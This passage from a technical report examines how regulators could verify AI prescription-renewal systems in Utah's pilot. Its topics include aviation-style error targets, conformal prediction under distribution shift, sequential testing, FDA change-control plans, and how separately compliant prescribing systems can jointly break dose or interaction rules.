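Aviation engineers establish their figure by working out how critical each function is, tracing its software back to detailed requirements, and combining the failure rates of separate parts. They don't sample flights until the bound is low enough. Two independent devices that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. An AI system and a physician who rely on the same incomplete record aren't independent, so multiplying their error rates doesn't give the rate at which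 both are wrong.

The one-in-a-billion target also suits only rules with a clear definition of failure, such as the ban on renewing controlled drugs. Physicians disagree about several per cent of renewals, so an error rate of one in a billion for "clinically appropriate" would have no agreed meaning. Waiting to use a system until it reaches that rate would harm patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate in its memorandum that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, although automated renewals could prevent only some of these.

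Aviation's practice of setting stricter limits for worse failures carries over better than the number itself. Levy and Perl propose dividing the total acceptable rate among different conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. For example, suppose the limit for all renewals is one error in 1,000, and 5 per cent of requests are for blood thinners. An error rate of 1 per cent for blood thinners and 0.05 per cent for everything else would satisfy it:

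> 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0005 = 0.000975

One blood-thinner renewal in 100 would be wrong even though the total looks strict. An authority that cared about severity would need a separate limit for blood thinners. To confirm a limit of one error in 1,000 for them, physicians would have to review 2,995 blood-thinner renewals without finding an error. Blood thinners make up 5 per cent of requests, so this would take about 60,000 requests in all.

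## Do statistical guarantees hold for each patient and over time?

An error rate for all renewals can hide a much higher rate for blood thinners, and it covers only the months in which physicians checked the decisions. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, comes closer to the individual decision by turning a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen average frequency, such as 90 per cent. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data, so it can be used with a language model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. But the guarantee is still an average over patients, and it holds only if future patients resemble past ones.

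### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a model reads a renewal request and gives a probability to each of two answers, "renew" and "don't renew". These probabilities may be badly wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard way to correct for this. It uses n requests that physicians have already judged and that the model never saw in training:

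1. For each request, compute a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the physician's answer. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Choose a permitted miss rate α, such as 10 per cent. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
3. For a new request, score each possible answer in the same way. The prediction set contains every answer whose score is at most q.

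With 99 judged requests and α at 10 per cent, k is 90. If the 90th lowest score is 0.65, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 35 per cent. If the model gives "renew" 97 per cent, the set contains only "renew". If it gives "renew" 60 per cent, the set contains both answers.

The proof that this works relies on exchangeability, the assumption that past and future cases could be shuffled without changing their joint probabilities. Imagine that a physician also judges the new request, so that there are 100 scores. If the requests are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions from lowest to highest. The set contains the physician's answer if the new score is at most q, which happens when it is among the 90 lowest. So the probability is 90 in 100. In general:

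> P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ k ÷ (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

Ties between scores can only raise this probability. Nothing in the argument depends on how good the model is.

The 90 per cent probability is an average over both new patients and possible samples of judged requests. Once a company has calibrated its system on one sample, the true coverage (how often the set contains the right answer) may be higher or lower than 90 per cent. With 99 judged requests, the true coverage lies between about 83 and 95 per cent in 19 samples out of 20. With 1,000, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 per cent. As with the agreement rates, "right" means only that the answer matches the physician's.

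### Deciding which cases to escalate

A prescribing system could act alone when the set contains exactly one answer and escalate when the set contains both answers or neither. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* describes a laboratory version of this rule, in which a pathologist reviews any blood cell whose set is empty or contains several types.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all requests, but the share can be far higher among the decisions that the system makes alone. For example, suppose a useless model gives "renew" a random probability between 0 and 1. With α at 10 per cent, q is about 0.9, so an answer enters the set if the model gives it a probability of at least 10 per cent. The system escalates the 80 per cent of requests in which both answers qualify. It decides the other 20 per cent alone and gets half of them wrong. Coverage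 is still the guaranteed 90 per cent, because the sets with both answers always contain the right one.

A better safeguard is to calibrate "don't renew" using only requests that physicians refused. Angelopoulos and Bates describe this approach for a cancer test, where a hospital might want 95 per cent coverage both among patients who have cancer and among those who don't. For prescriptions, it would guarantee that, on average, the system wrongly renews at most a fraction α of the requests a physician would refuse.

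This takes more data. The calculation needs at least 19 refused requests when α is 5 per cent, and 99 when α is 1 per cent. With fewer, every set includes "don't renew", so the system never renews anything on its own. If physicians refuse 2 per cent of requests, collecting 99 refusals takes about 4,950 requests, more than twice as many as Doctronic received in its first nine months.

### Limiting expected harm

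Some wrong renewals are worse than others. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) presents a method that limits an average loss instead of a miss rate. Suppose the loss is 1 for wrongly renewing a blood thinner, 0.1 for wrongly renewing an allergy tablet, and 0 for a correct or escalated decision. The system renews only if the model's probability for "renew" is at least λ (lambda), so a higher λ means more escalation. The method tries different values of λ on n judged requests and chooses the lowest that satisfies:

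> average loss on the n requests ≤ α − (B − α) ÷ n

B is the largest possible loss, here 1. The subtraction ensures that the average loss over all n + 1 requests would be at most α even if the new request had loss B. If the requests are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new request is then at most α.

With 1,000 judged requests and α at 0.01, the limit on average loss per request is 0.00901, or 9.01 in total. That allows nine wrong renewals of blood thinners or 90 of allergy tablets.

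The loss must never rise when the system becomes more cautious. A loss that also counted the harm of making patients wait would violate this condition, because escalating more requests causes more delay. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that, for some losses that violate it, the method can produce an expected loss close to the maximum B, whatever α the user chose.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers a way to extend the guarantee to losses that can rise with caution. It splits the original proof into two steps. The first shows that if a loss never rises with caution, the choice of λ is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one case has little effect on the resulting loss. The second shows that stability is enough to control the risk. A regulator who wants to count delays could therefore still get a guarantee, but someone would first have to prove that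 the choice of λ is stable for that loss.

### Averages, groups and individuals

Suppose a system's prediction sets contain the right answer for 900 of 1,000 patients, exactly the 90 per cent that its developer chose. Fifty of the patients have kidney disease, and the sets contain the right answer for only 25 of them. For the other 950 patients, 875 sets are correct, or 92 per cent. The average guarantee holds even though the sets are wrong for half of the patients with kidney disease.

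Coverage could be zero for one group of patients even when the overall guarantee holds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range within which a drug will lower their blood pressure. These ranges could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

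One remedy is to raise the overall coverage. If the system missed only five of the 1,000 patients, then even if all five were among the 50 with kidney disease, 90 per cent of that group would still have correct sets. To guarantee a miss rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of patients, it is enough to hold the overall miss rate to α × δ. Here that is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so overall coverage of 99.5 per cent is enough. The sets become much larger, and the system escalates many more requests. Barber and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no method that protects every possible group of that size can do meaningfully better.

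Vladimir Vovk, a co-inventor of conformal prediction, and separately Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that without assumptions about the data, exact coverage for every patient is possible only if the prediction sets are uninformative. For a numerical prediction such as a fall in blood pressure, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average.

Suppose a request has only two possible answers, "renew" and "don't renew", and the patient's exact combination of age, weight and laboratory results appears nowhere in the judged requests. The data then can't rule out either answer. A method that guarantees 90 per cent coverage whichever answer is right must include each one at least 90 per cent of the time. It therefore includes both at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever it includes both, the system escalates. The useless model with random probabilities also escalated 80 per cent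 of requests.

Coverage for individual patients can improve as the data grow if we assume that similar patients need similar decisions, because the judged requests then contain information about a new patient. This assumption is reasonable for small differences in weight but not for a positive pregnancy test, which can reverse the decision for an otherwise unchanged patient. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) surveys other compromises, including one that assumes the scores follow a mixture of simpler distributions.

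The other way around the result is to name the groups in advance and calibrate separately for each. Angelopoulos and Bates set out the guarantee, which holds in every named group and requires only exchangeability. Utah's practice of qualifying each group of medicines separately would fit this approach well. A group needs at least nine judged requests for 90 per cent coverage and 99 for 99 per cent. If 5 per cent of requests are for blood thinners, collecting 99 blood-thinner requests would take about 2,000 requests in total.

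Coverage within a named group is still an average. The blood-thinner group could have 90 per cent coverage while its patients with kidney disease have 50 per cent. Someone has to suspect a problem before naming the group, and the system must know which patients belong to it. Barber and colleagues also studied groups of patients similar to the one being treated, and coverage within such a group is closer to what a patient wants to know. Keeping the sets small becomes harder as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

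### When the patients change

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift, when the cases a system handles differ from those used to calibrate it. A renewal service might start to attract older patients, or a new guideline might change which renewals are appropriate.

Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for a change in the mix of patients. Suppose half the patients in the calibration sample were over 65, but 80 per cent of current patients are. Each older patient's score gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, and each younger patient's score gets 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The method then chooses q from the weighted scores, which restores the guarantee.

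Weighting works only if the weights are right and a given kind of patient still needs the same decision as before. The second condition fails when the rules change, as they did when Utah removed flecainide from the formulary, and weighting by age can't correct for that. Weighting also makes the sample less informative. By a standard formula, 1,000 cases with these weights give about as much information as 735 unweighted ones.

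For gradual changes, a company can give recent cases more weight or discard old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound on the damage:

> coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (weighted average of ε)

Here ε measures how far each old case's distribution is from today's, as the largest difference between the probabilities the two give to any event. If ε is at most 0.02 for every case in use, coverage of 90 per cent can fall to 86 per cent at worst. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the bound explains why recent data are better but doesn't guarantee a specific level of coverage.

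Recent data may also be scarce. Doctronic's third phase is projected to have fewer than seven reviews a month, so collecting 99 reviewed renewals would take more than 14 months. By then, the oldest might no longer be representative.

### What happened to coverage in clinical studies

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports the worst recent result, from tests of several kidney disease models with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Coverage fell from 97 per cent on patients from the original dataset to between 22 and 25 per cent on patients from MIMIC, a database of US hospital records. Two of the models still gave a single answer for at least 99 per cent of the MIMIC patients. A system that acted without human review whenever one of these models gave a single answer would have escalated almost no patients and been wrong for about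 three-quarters of them.

*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports a milder result. Coverage fell from 90.4 to 84.2 per cent when the images came from a different source, again with a target of 90 per cent. The system became more cautious and produced larger prediction sets, but they were not large enough to meet the target. A stricter rule for acting without a specialist accepted 32 per cent of the original cases and 11.5 per cent of the new ones, yet accuracy on the accepted cases still fell from 98 to 93 per cent.

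Weighting did not improve coverage in a study of pancreatic cancer, *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*. The target was 95 per cent, but coverage on a new group of patients was 84.7 per cent with or without weights. The weights may have been poor, or the link between gene activity and cancer type may have differed between the groups, a difference that weighting can't correct.

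Recalibrating on local cases worked much better. The blood-cell researchers calibrated on 1,000 labelled images from a new source and measured coverage on another 1,000. Coverage was 94.6, 90.2 and 80.4 per cent for targets of 95, 90 and 80 per cent. The theory predicts this because random halves of one dataset are exchangeable.

However, restoring the guarantee through local calibration can leave few cases that the system can handle without a specialist. *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis* reports on models that read retinal scans from other sites. On the harder of two changes of site, one model's coverage rose from 75 per cent without local data to 95 per cent after calibration on a tenth of the local cases, but the share of scans with a single answer fell from 95 to 21 per cent. Under the escalation rule above, a specialist would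 have to read about four scans in five.

A detectable shift in the data doesn't always cause a large failure. In *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, a statistical test found a difference between the original lymphoma samples and samples from an outside source. Of the 129 outside samples that the underlying model got wrong, the conformal method still marked 112 as uncertain.

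Outside medicine, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares eight supply-chain tasks across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1 per cent in some and by more than 70 per cent in others. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight but gave almost no indication of which tasks would fail. Models that relied heavily on a single input tended to fail worst, and a company could check for that reliance before release. Eight tasks are too few to be conclusive, though the pattern also held across 16 tasks in nine fields.

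### Watching a system in use

Coverage can be measured only when the right answers are known. The share of cases a system escalates can be measured without them, so it could serve as an early warning. *The dashboard says “perfect”* reports a test of this idea on software that detects network intrusions. When researchers calibrated the software on one year's data and used it on another's, coverage fell from 90 per cent to between 15 and 38 per cent. The share of cases without a single clear answer rose to between 42 and 85 per cent, up to nine times its usual level.

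A rise like that is a good reason to investigate, but a steady rate is not evidence of safety. The two kidney-disease models gave single answers almost every time while their coverage fell sharply, so monitoring their escalation rate would not have revealed the problem. A regulator therefore still needs physicians to check a random sample of the decisions the system makes alone.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, uses such checks to correct the system as it runs. It makes no assumption about how patients change. After each request, it adjusts the miss rate used to build the next set:

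> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

Here αₜ is the miss rate in use at request t, α is the target miss rate, and γ (gamma) is the step size. missₜ is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10 per cent and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger. A set that includes the right answer raises αₜ by 0.005.

If αₜ falls to zero or below, the set contains every answer and can't miss. If αₜ reaches 1 or more, the set is empty and must miss. So αₜ always turns back and stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the adjustments over T requests then gives:

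> difference between the average miss rate and α ≤ (1 + γ) ÷ (γ × T)

After 1,000 requests, the average miss rate is within 2.1 percentage points of the target, even if someone trying to defeat the system chooses the patients.

The method needs the right answer to every request, including those the system decided alone. Answers from escalated cases aren't enough, because a set that contains both answers never misses. A system updated only on those cases would record no misses and become steadily less cautious. The guarantee is also a long-run average. It allows a run of misses after a sudden change, and the larger sets that follow help only later patients.

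### Tests that allow repeated looks

A regulator will want to check a system's results often, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. If a monthly test on fresh cases has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Conversely, a company that keeps adding cases until its results look good enough raises the chance of a false pass.

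Sequential tests solve both problems by treating the evidence as a bet. Suppose the acceptable error rate is 2 per cent and the regulator wants to detect a rise to 6 per cent. The regulator starts with one imaginary dollar and updates it after each reviewed decision:

- If the decision was wrong, multiply by 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3.
- If it was right, multiply by 0.94 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.96.

If the true error rate is 2 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94 ÷ 0.98) = 1. The bet is fair, so the regulator can't expect to gain. Jean Ville showed in 1939 that the chance of a fair bet ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. The regulator can therefore check the total after every decision and raise an alarm when it reaches 20 dollars, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the system.

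If the error rate rose to 6 per cent, the alarm would come after an average of 112 to 153 reviewed decisions, counting from a total of one dollar. At seven reviews a month, that would take at least 16 months on average. The mathematics can remove the penalty for checking the results often, but having few reviews still delays the alarm.

The same kind of bet can show that a system is good enough. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 2 per cent, an ordinary binomial bound needs 149 error-free decisions, and the regulator must fix that number beforehand. A bet designed to detect a rate of 0.5 per cent needs 198 error-free decisions, but it lets the regulator stop at any point.

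These tests require that the chance of an error on each reviewed decision be at most 2 per cent, given everything that came before, and that reviewers choose decisions at random. They don't require exchangeability. If a company chose which renewals to send for review, the results would apply only to those renewals.

### What a model update does to earlier evidence

Every score, threshold and error count applies to only one version of a model. If Doctronic replaced its language model, the formulary check would still hold, but the agreement rates from earlier reviews would describe software no longer in use.

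Some of the old evidence can be rescued with a simple inequality:

> P(new version is wrong) ≤ P(old version is wrong) + P(the versions differ)

The company can run stored requests through both versions and count how often they disagree, without involving a physician. Suppose the old version made no errors in 2,995 reviewed cases, and the two versions agree on another 2,995 stored requests. The old version's error rate and the rate of disagreement are then each at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The new version's error rate is at most the sum of the two, 0.2 per cent, with at least 90 per cent confidence, as long as the patient population hasn't changed.

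This works less well for a chatbot that interviews patients, because the new version might ask different questions and a stored conversation contains only the answers to the old ones. A company could also recalibrate the new version on requests that physicians have already judged, but only if it did not train that version on them. Physicians' corrections are attractive training data, so the company has to divide these requests between training and recalibration.

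### Authorising changes in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI normally need a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without seeking a new authorisation for each one.

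The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). A plan describes the planned changes, sets out the methods for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can break the law.

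The December 2024 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* explained the testing in detail. Changes had to keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer was to set success criteria in advance and keep test data separate from training data. If a new version failed the criteria and the manufacturer could not resolve the failure, the manufacturer was to record it and not release the change.

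The agency also recommended comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If each update were allowed to be half a percentage point less accurate than the version before it, ten updates could lower accuracy by five points even though each one passed.

For a renewal system, a plan might allow retraining on new cases for drugs already on the formulary, and require the new version to complete 2,995 fresh renewals without an error. The plan fixes in advance what new evidence the manufacturer must collect, so nobody can choose an easier test after seeing the results. It doesn't carry the old evidence over to the new version. Writing first prescriptions would be a different use and would need a new authorisation.

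Device regulators from several countries have agreed on similar principles in IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). They want criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, suited to the risk and clinically meaningful. The document imposes no requirements, and some countries may not accept such plans.

Adaptive methods are a harder case because they change the system after every request. In 2024 the FDA was willing to consider plans with automatic changes and suggested that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. For adaptive conformal prediction, a boundary could be a ceiling on αₜ, so a long run of correct answers could never make the system less cautious than the version the agency reviewed. The ceiling can only make the prediction sets larger, so the average miss rate would stay below the target plus the same small margin.

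The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise it in the fiscal year that began in October 2026 and to draft advice on generative AI, which powers chatbots such as Doctronic's.

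## When do separately compliant systems break a rule together?

A guarantee about one system does not cover what happens when a patient uses two. A joint rule, such as a limit on a patient's total dose, applies to the combined effect of several decisions. A guarantee composes if it holds for several systems together whenever it holds for each one. Guarantees about joint rules often fail to compose, even when every system works as designed.

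### Two constructed examples

Both of these examples are hypothetical, and public accounts of the Utah pilots report no case like either.

In the first, a patient has two acetaminophen prescriptions that have run out, one for back pain and one for arthritis. Each is for four 650-milligram tablets a day, or 2.6 g. The patient asks a different AI service to renew each one. Both services enforce a limit of 4 g a day, the usual maximum for adults, because larger amounts can damage the liver.

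1. At 9:00 both systems read the patient's record, which lists no current acetaminophen.
2. At 9:01 system A adds its order to the recorded total. The result is 0 + 2.6 = 2.6 g, which is under the limit, so it sends the order.
3. At 9:02 system B does the same sum with the record it read at 9:00, and sends its order too.
4. The patient collects both prescriptions and takes 5.2 g a day.

Both monitors worked correctly. Each guarantees that its system never takes the recorded total above 4 g, and neither system did. The record was accurate when the monitors read it, but it went out of date during their checks.

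In the second example, a patient has run out of the antidepressant sertraline and the painkiller naproxen. Sertraline is an SSRI (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor) and naproxen is an NSAID (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug). Both types of drug make bleeding more likely, especially in the stomach, and taking them together raises the risk further. Doctors sometimes prescribe both, so suppose the rule is that a clinician must review the case before a patient takes them together.

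A psychiatric service and a general service each check the same record and find neither sertraline nor naproxen active. The psychiatric service renews the sertraline, and the general service renews the naproxen. Either service would have escalated if it had seen the other's order, but no clinician reviews the combination.

The danger lasts for as long as one system's decision takes to appear in the record that the other reads, which can be longer than a minute. Suppose it takes two days, because the record lists a drug only after a pharmacy has dispensed it. If the patient makes each request at a random time in a 90-day period, the two requests fall within two days of each other about 4 per cent of the time (1 − (88/90)²). Patients who renew several drugs in one sitting, as many of Doctronic's do, would have this problem more often.

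### Write skew

Database engineers call this fault write skew. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, by Hal Berenson and co-authors, described it in 1995. Many databases give each transaction, a group of reads and writes that belong together, a snapshot of the data from the moment it starts. If two simultaneous transactions change the same entry, the database cancels one. Write skew happens when two transactions read the same data but change different entries, and the changes together break a rule that neither breaks alone. The database finds no conflict because each entry changed only once.

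A common textbook example is also medical. A hospital needs at least one doctor on call. Two are on call, and both ask to go off call at the same moment. The software checks each request separately and finds two doctors on call both times, so it approves both requests and deletes both doctors' entries, leaving nobody on call.

Write skew can be recognised by comparing the result with what would have happened if the decisions had come one after the other. If system B had read the record after system A's order appeared there, it would have calculated 2.6 + 2.6 = 5.2 g and stopped. System A would likewise have stopped if B had ordered first, so the 5.2 g total is possible only because the decisions overlapped. A serializable database prevents such results by making some transactions wait or start again. Two prescribing companies with separate databases have no such mechanism between them.

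### An exact test

Peter Bailis and co-authors worked out exactly which rules are at risk in *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems* (2014). Suppose two systems start from the same state S₀, such as a patient's list of medicines. Working separately, they reach states S₁ and S₂. The merged state, written S₁ ⊔ S₂, contains the changes that both made. A rule I is invariant confluent if merging two permitted states always gives a permitted state:

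> I(S₁) ∧ I(S₂) → I(S₁ ⊔ S₂)

This must hold for every S₁ and S₂ that the systems can reach from a shared starting state without breaking the rule on the way. Bailis and co-authors proved that systems can decide independently and still be guaranteed to preserve a rule if and only if the rule passes this test.

The "if" part has a short proof. Each system checks that its own result is permitted, and the test then ensures that the merged state is permitted too. That state becomes the next shared starting point, so the same argument applies to the next round.

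For the "only if" part, suppose that some permitted S₁ and S₂ merge into a forbidden state, and that the connection between the systems is down. System A receives the same information as it would if system B were idle, so nothing in that information rules out S₁. Likewise, nothing in system B's information rules out S₂. If the systems enter these states, the merged state breaks the rule once the connection returns. The systems can prevent this only by waiting for each other's messages or by refusing some decisions that would not have broken the rule.

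The table applies the test to four rules.

| Rule | After system A's decision | After system B's decision | Merged state | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every renewed drug is on the formulary. | Sertraline, which is listed | Naproxen, which is listed | Two listed drugs | Yes |
| No patient takes an SSRI and an NSAID without a clinician's review. | SSRI only | NSAID only | Both, with no review | No |
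| The patient's total acetaminophen is at most 4 g a day. | 2.6 g | 2.6 g | 5.2 g | No |
| At least one service is responsible for following up the patient. | A has withdrawn, B remains | B has withdrawn, A remains | Nobody is responsible | No |

Any number of systems that each follow the formulary rule also follow it together, because if every drug on each system's list is permitted, so is every drug on the combined list. The same is true of any rule that applies to each order separately, such as the ban on controlled substances. However, the formulary must stay the same while the systems are deciding, or their combined orders could include a renewal for a drug that has just been removed from the formulary.

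Whether a rule passes also depends on which decisions the systems can make. The SSRI and NSAID rule would pass if none of the services could prescribe NSAIDs and the patient had no other source of them. Any number of independent dose reductions cannot break an upper limit on dose, since they can only lower the total.

The follow-up duty in the table concerns who is responsible at a given moment. The simpler rule that someone eventually calls the patient is a liveness property, so no single state can break it and the test doesn't apply. The version in the table passes the test if services can take on responsibility but not give it up. It fails if a service may drop a patient after seeing that another service is responsible, as in the on-call doctors example. Requiring exactly one responsible service would add a second way to fail, because two services could both take on the patient.

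If a rule fails the test, independent checks can't guarantee that it will hold, though it may rarely or never be broken. Many rules pass. Bailis and co-authors applied the test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier, and 10 of its 12 consistency rules passed. A regulator could test the rules in a prescribing agreement the same way and ask companies to coordinate only on those that fail.

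### The theorem that safety is non-compositional

The same problem appears in recent research on AI agents. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can together reach something forbidden even when neither can reach anything forbidden alone.

The proof treats a system as a set of capabilities, which are the things it can do or obtain. Rules define which capabilities lead to others. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

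The counterexample needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. There is one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f. Then:

> cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
>
> cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
>
> cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ is safe, but the two together are not. In the second prescribing example, u₁ is an active SSRI, u₂ is an active NSAID, and f is a bleeding risk that no clinician has reviewed. This risk can arise without the two AI systems exchanging anything, because the drugs combine in the patient's body.

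This proves only that safety can fail to compose. Safety does compose whenever each rule has a single prerequisite. Suppose two agents together reach f under such rules. Each step back from f leads to exactly one earlier capability, so the chain ends at a single capability that one of the agents had at the start. That agent could have reached f alone, so it was not safe.

The formulary rule composes for a similar reason, since an unlisted drug breaks it regardless of which other drugs are prescribed. Individual checks are enough for rules that pass the test of Bailis and co-authors, so Spera goes too far in writing that any architecture that checks components individually has "no formal guarantee of system-level safety". In that test's terms, the merged state here is the union of two sets, and the theorem gives a case in which the union of two permitted sets is not permitted.

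Spera acknowledges that the underlying observation is not new mathematics and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Spera's contribution is to apply the observation to AI agents. Spera also examines 900 recorded runs in which AI agents used several tools, drawn from two public collections of tasks, and finds that 42.6 per cent of the runs contained a step with more than one prerequisite. Such steps are evidently common, but the figure doesn't measure how often they lead to anything forbidden.

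Two other theorems in the paper are wrong, though neither affects the counterexample. One is that adding a capability to a larger set never brings more new capabilities than adding it to a smaller one. But adding u₂ to the empty set brings one new capability, and adding it to {u₁} brings two. The other is that it is computationally hard to recognise a minimal unsafe set, which is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. But recognising one only requires computing the closure of the whole set and the closure with each member left out in turn, and the paper gives a fast method for computing closures.

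Minimal unsafe sets are still useful. Spera shows that individually safe systems are unsafe together exactly when their pooled capabilities contain one of these sets. For prescriptions, a minimal unsafe set would be a dangerous combination of drugs in which every smaller combination is acceptable.

Some of these sets have more than two members. ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril lower blood pressure, and doctors so often add a diuretic that Doctronic's formulary lists the two as a single tablet. Taking an NSAID as well can injure the kidneys. In a 2013 study of British patients on blood-pressure drugs, Francesco Lapi and co-authors reported that adding an NSAID to a diuretic plus an ACE inhibitor or similar drug raised the rate of acute kidney injury by 31 per cent. They found no clear increase when patients took an NSAID with only one of the other two. A monitor that used those findings to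 check drugs only in pairs would allow all three.

Checking larger combinations takes much more work. A formulary of 190 drugs has 190 entries to approve, but 17,955 pairs and 1,125,180 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, and existing interaction databases cover many of the rest. But someone has to decide which combinations count as unsafe before any system can check for them.

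### When good guidelines collide

Doctors faced a version of this problem long before AI systems began to prescribe. Expert panels usually write each clinical guideline for one disease, but many older patients have several diseases.

Cynthia Boyd and co-authors showed the effect in 2005 with a hypothetical 79-year-old woman who had diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. If her doctors followed the US guideline for each condition, she would take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, spread over five times, at a cost of $406 a month. She would also have to follow complicated instructions on diet, exercise and monitoring. The treatments could also work against each other. For example, an NSAID for arthritis can raise the blood pressure that another guideline aims to lower. Most of the guidelines included no advice on adapting their recommendations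 for older patients with several conditions.

Siobhan Dumbreck and co-authors counted such conflicts in 2015 by comparing the drugs recommended in UK national guidelines for three conditions with the guidelines for 11 others. The table gives the number of potentially serious interactions.

| Guideline | With drugs recommended for the other conditions | With the other conditions themselves |
|---|---|---|
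| Type 2 diabetes | 133 | 32 |
| Heart failure | 111 | 10 |
| Depression | 89 | 6 |

Of the 48 interactions between a drug and a condition, 43 involved chronic kidney disease. The three guidelines mentioned few of the interactions in either column.

These are counts of possible conflicts between recommendations, not of patients harmed. Some of the drugs are second choices that few patients take, and a doctor who notices a conflict can choose something else. Still, although experts used good evidence to write each guideline, following one correctly did not ensure that its treatments were safe alongside another's.

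In the two constructed examples of write skew, both systems had the right rule but lacked up-to-date information. When guidelines collide, the rule itself can be missing. A system that followed the depression guideline exactly could have perfect information about a patient's painkillers and still renew the antidepressant, if the guideline didn't require a check for them. To enforce a joint rule, a system therefore needs both the rule in its specification and up-to-date information about the other systems' decisions. Dumbreck and co-authors' counts suggest that single-disease guidelines often omit the rule.

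### What each Utah system can see

Three companies in the Utah program have agreements to renew prescriptions: Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each has its own formulary, and these range from about 20 to about 200 drugs.

TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) names 13 drugs that Legion's system may renew, and 11 of them were also on Doctronic's original list. A patient with accounts at both companies could in principle get the same antidepressant from both. Doctronic's identity check stops a patient from doing this with two Doctronic accounts, but it can't detect a Legion account.

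Drugs on one list can also interact with drugs on the other. Legion's 13 drugs include five SSRIs, and Doctronic's original formulary includes nine NSAIDs, which makes 45 SSRI-NSAID pairs like the one in the second example.

Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that its system checks for all drug interactions "on every renewal". The system uses the patient's answers and the Surescripts database, so it should catch a drug from Legion that the patient mentions or that already appears in the database. But the state describes the Surescripts data Doctronic gets as a record of dispensed drugs, so it might not include a renewal that Legion approved an hour ago and the patient hasn't yet collected.

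It is less clear what information Legion's system can access. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the pilot doesn't list the records the system consults, and it doesn't include a drug from another service among the reasons for escalating a case.

Only the patient is sure to know about both requests, so asking them is a sensible safeguard. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that Doctronic's system ask patients several questions before renewing any of three drugs that prevent clots. One question is whether they have recently started an NSAID or aspirin, and a "yes" would send the case to a physician. The answer can be more current than any database, but the patient has to know that ibuprofen is an NSAID and remember taking it.

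A pharmacist may also notice the combination. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy administration, points out in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that pharmacists know about all the medicines being dispensed to a patient. This is most reliable when the patient uses a single pharmacy. Nau also warns that the patient's usual doctor wouldn't know about an AI renewal without looking for it.

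### Would access to health records help?

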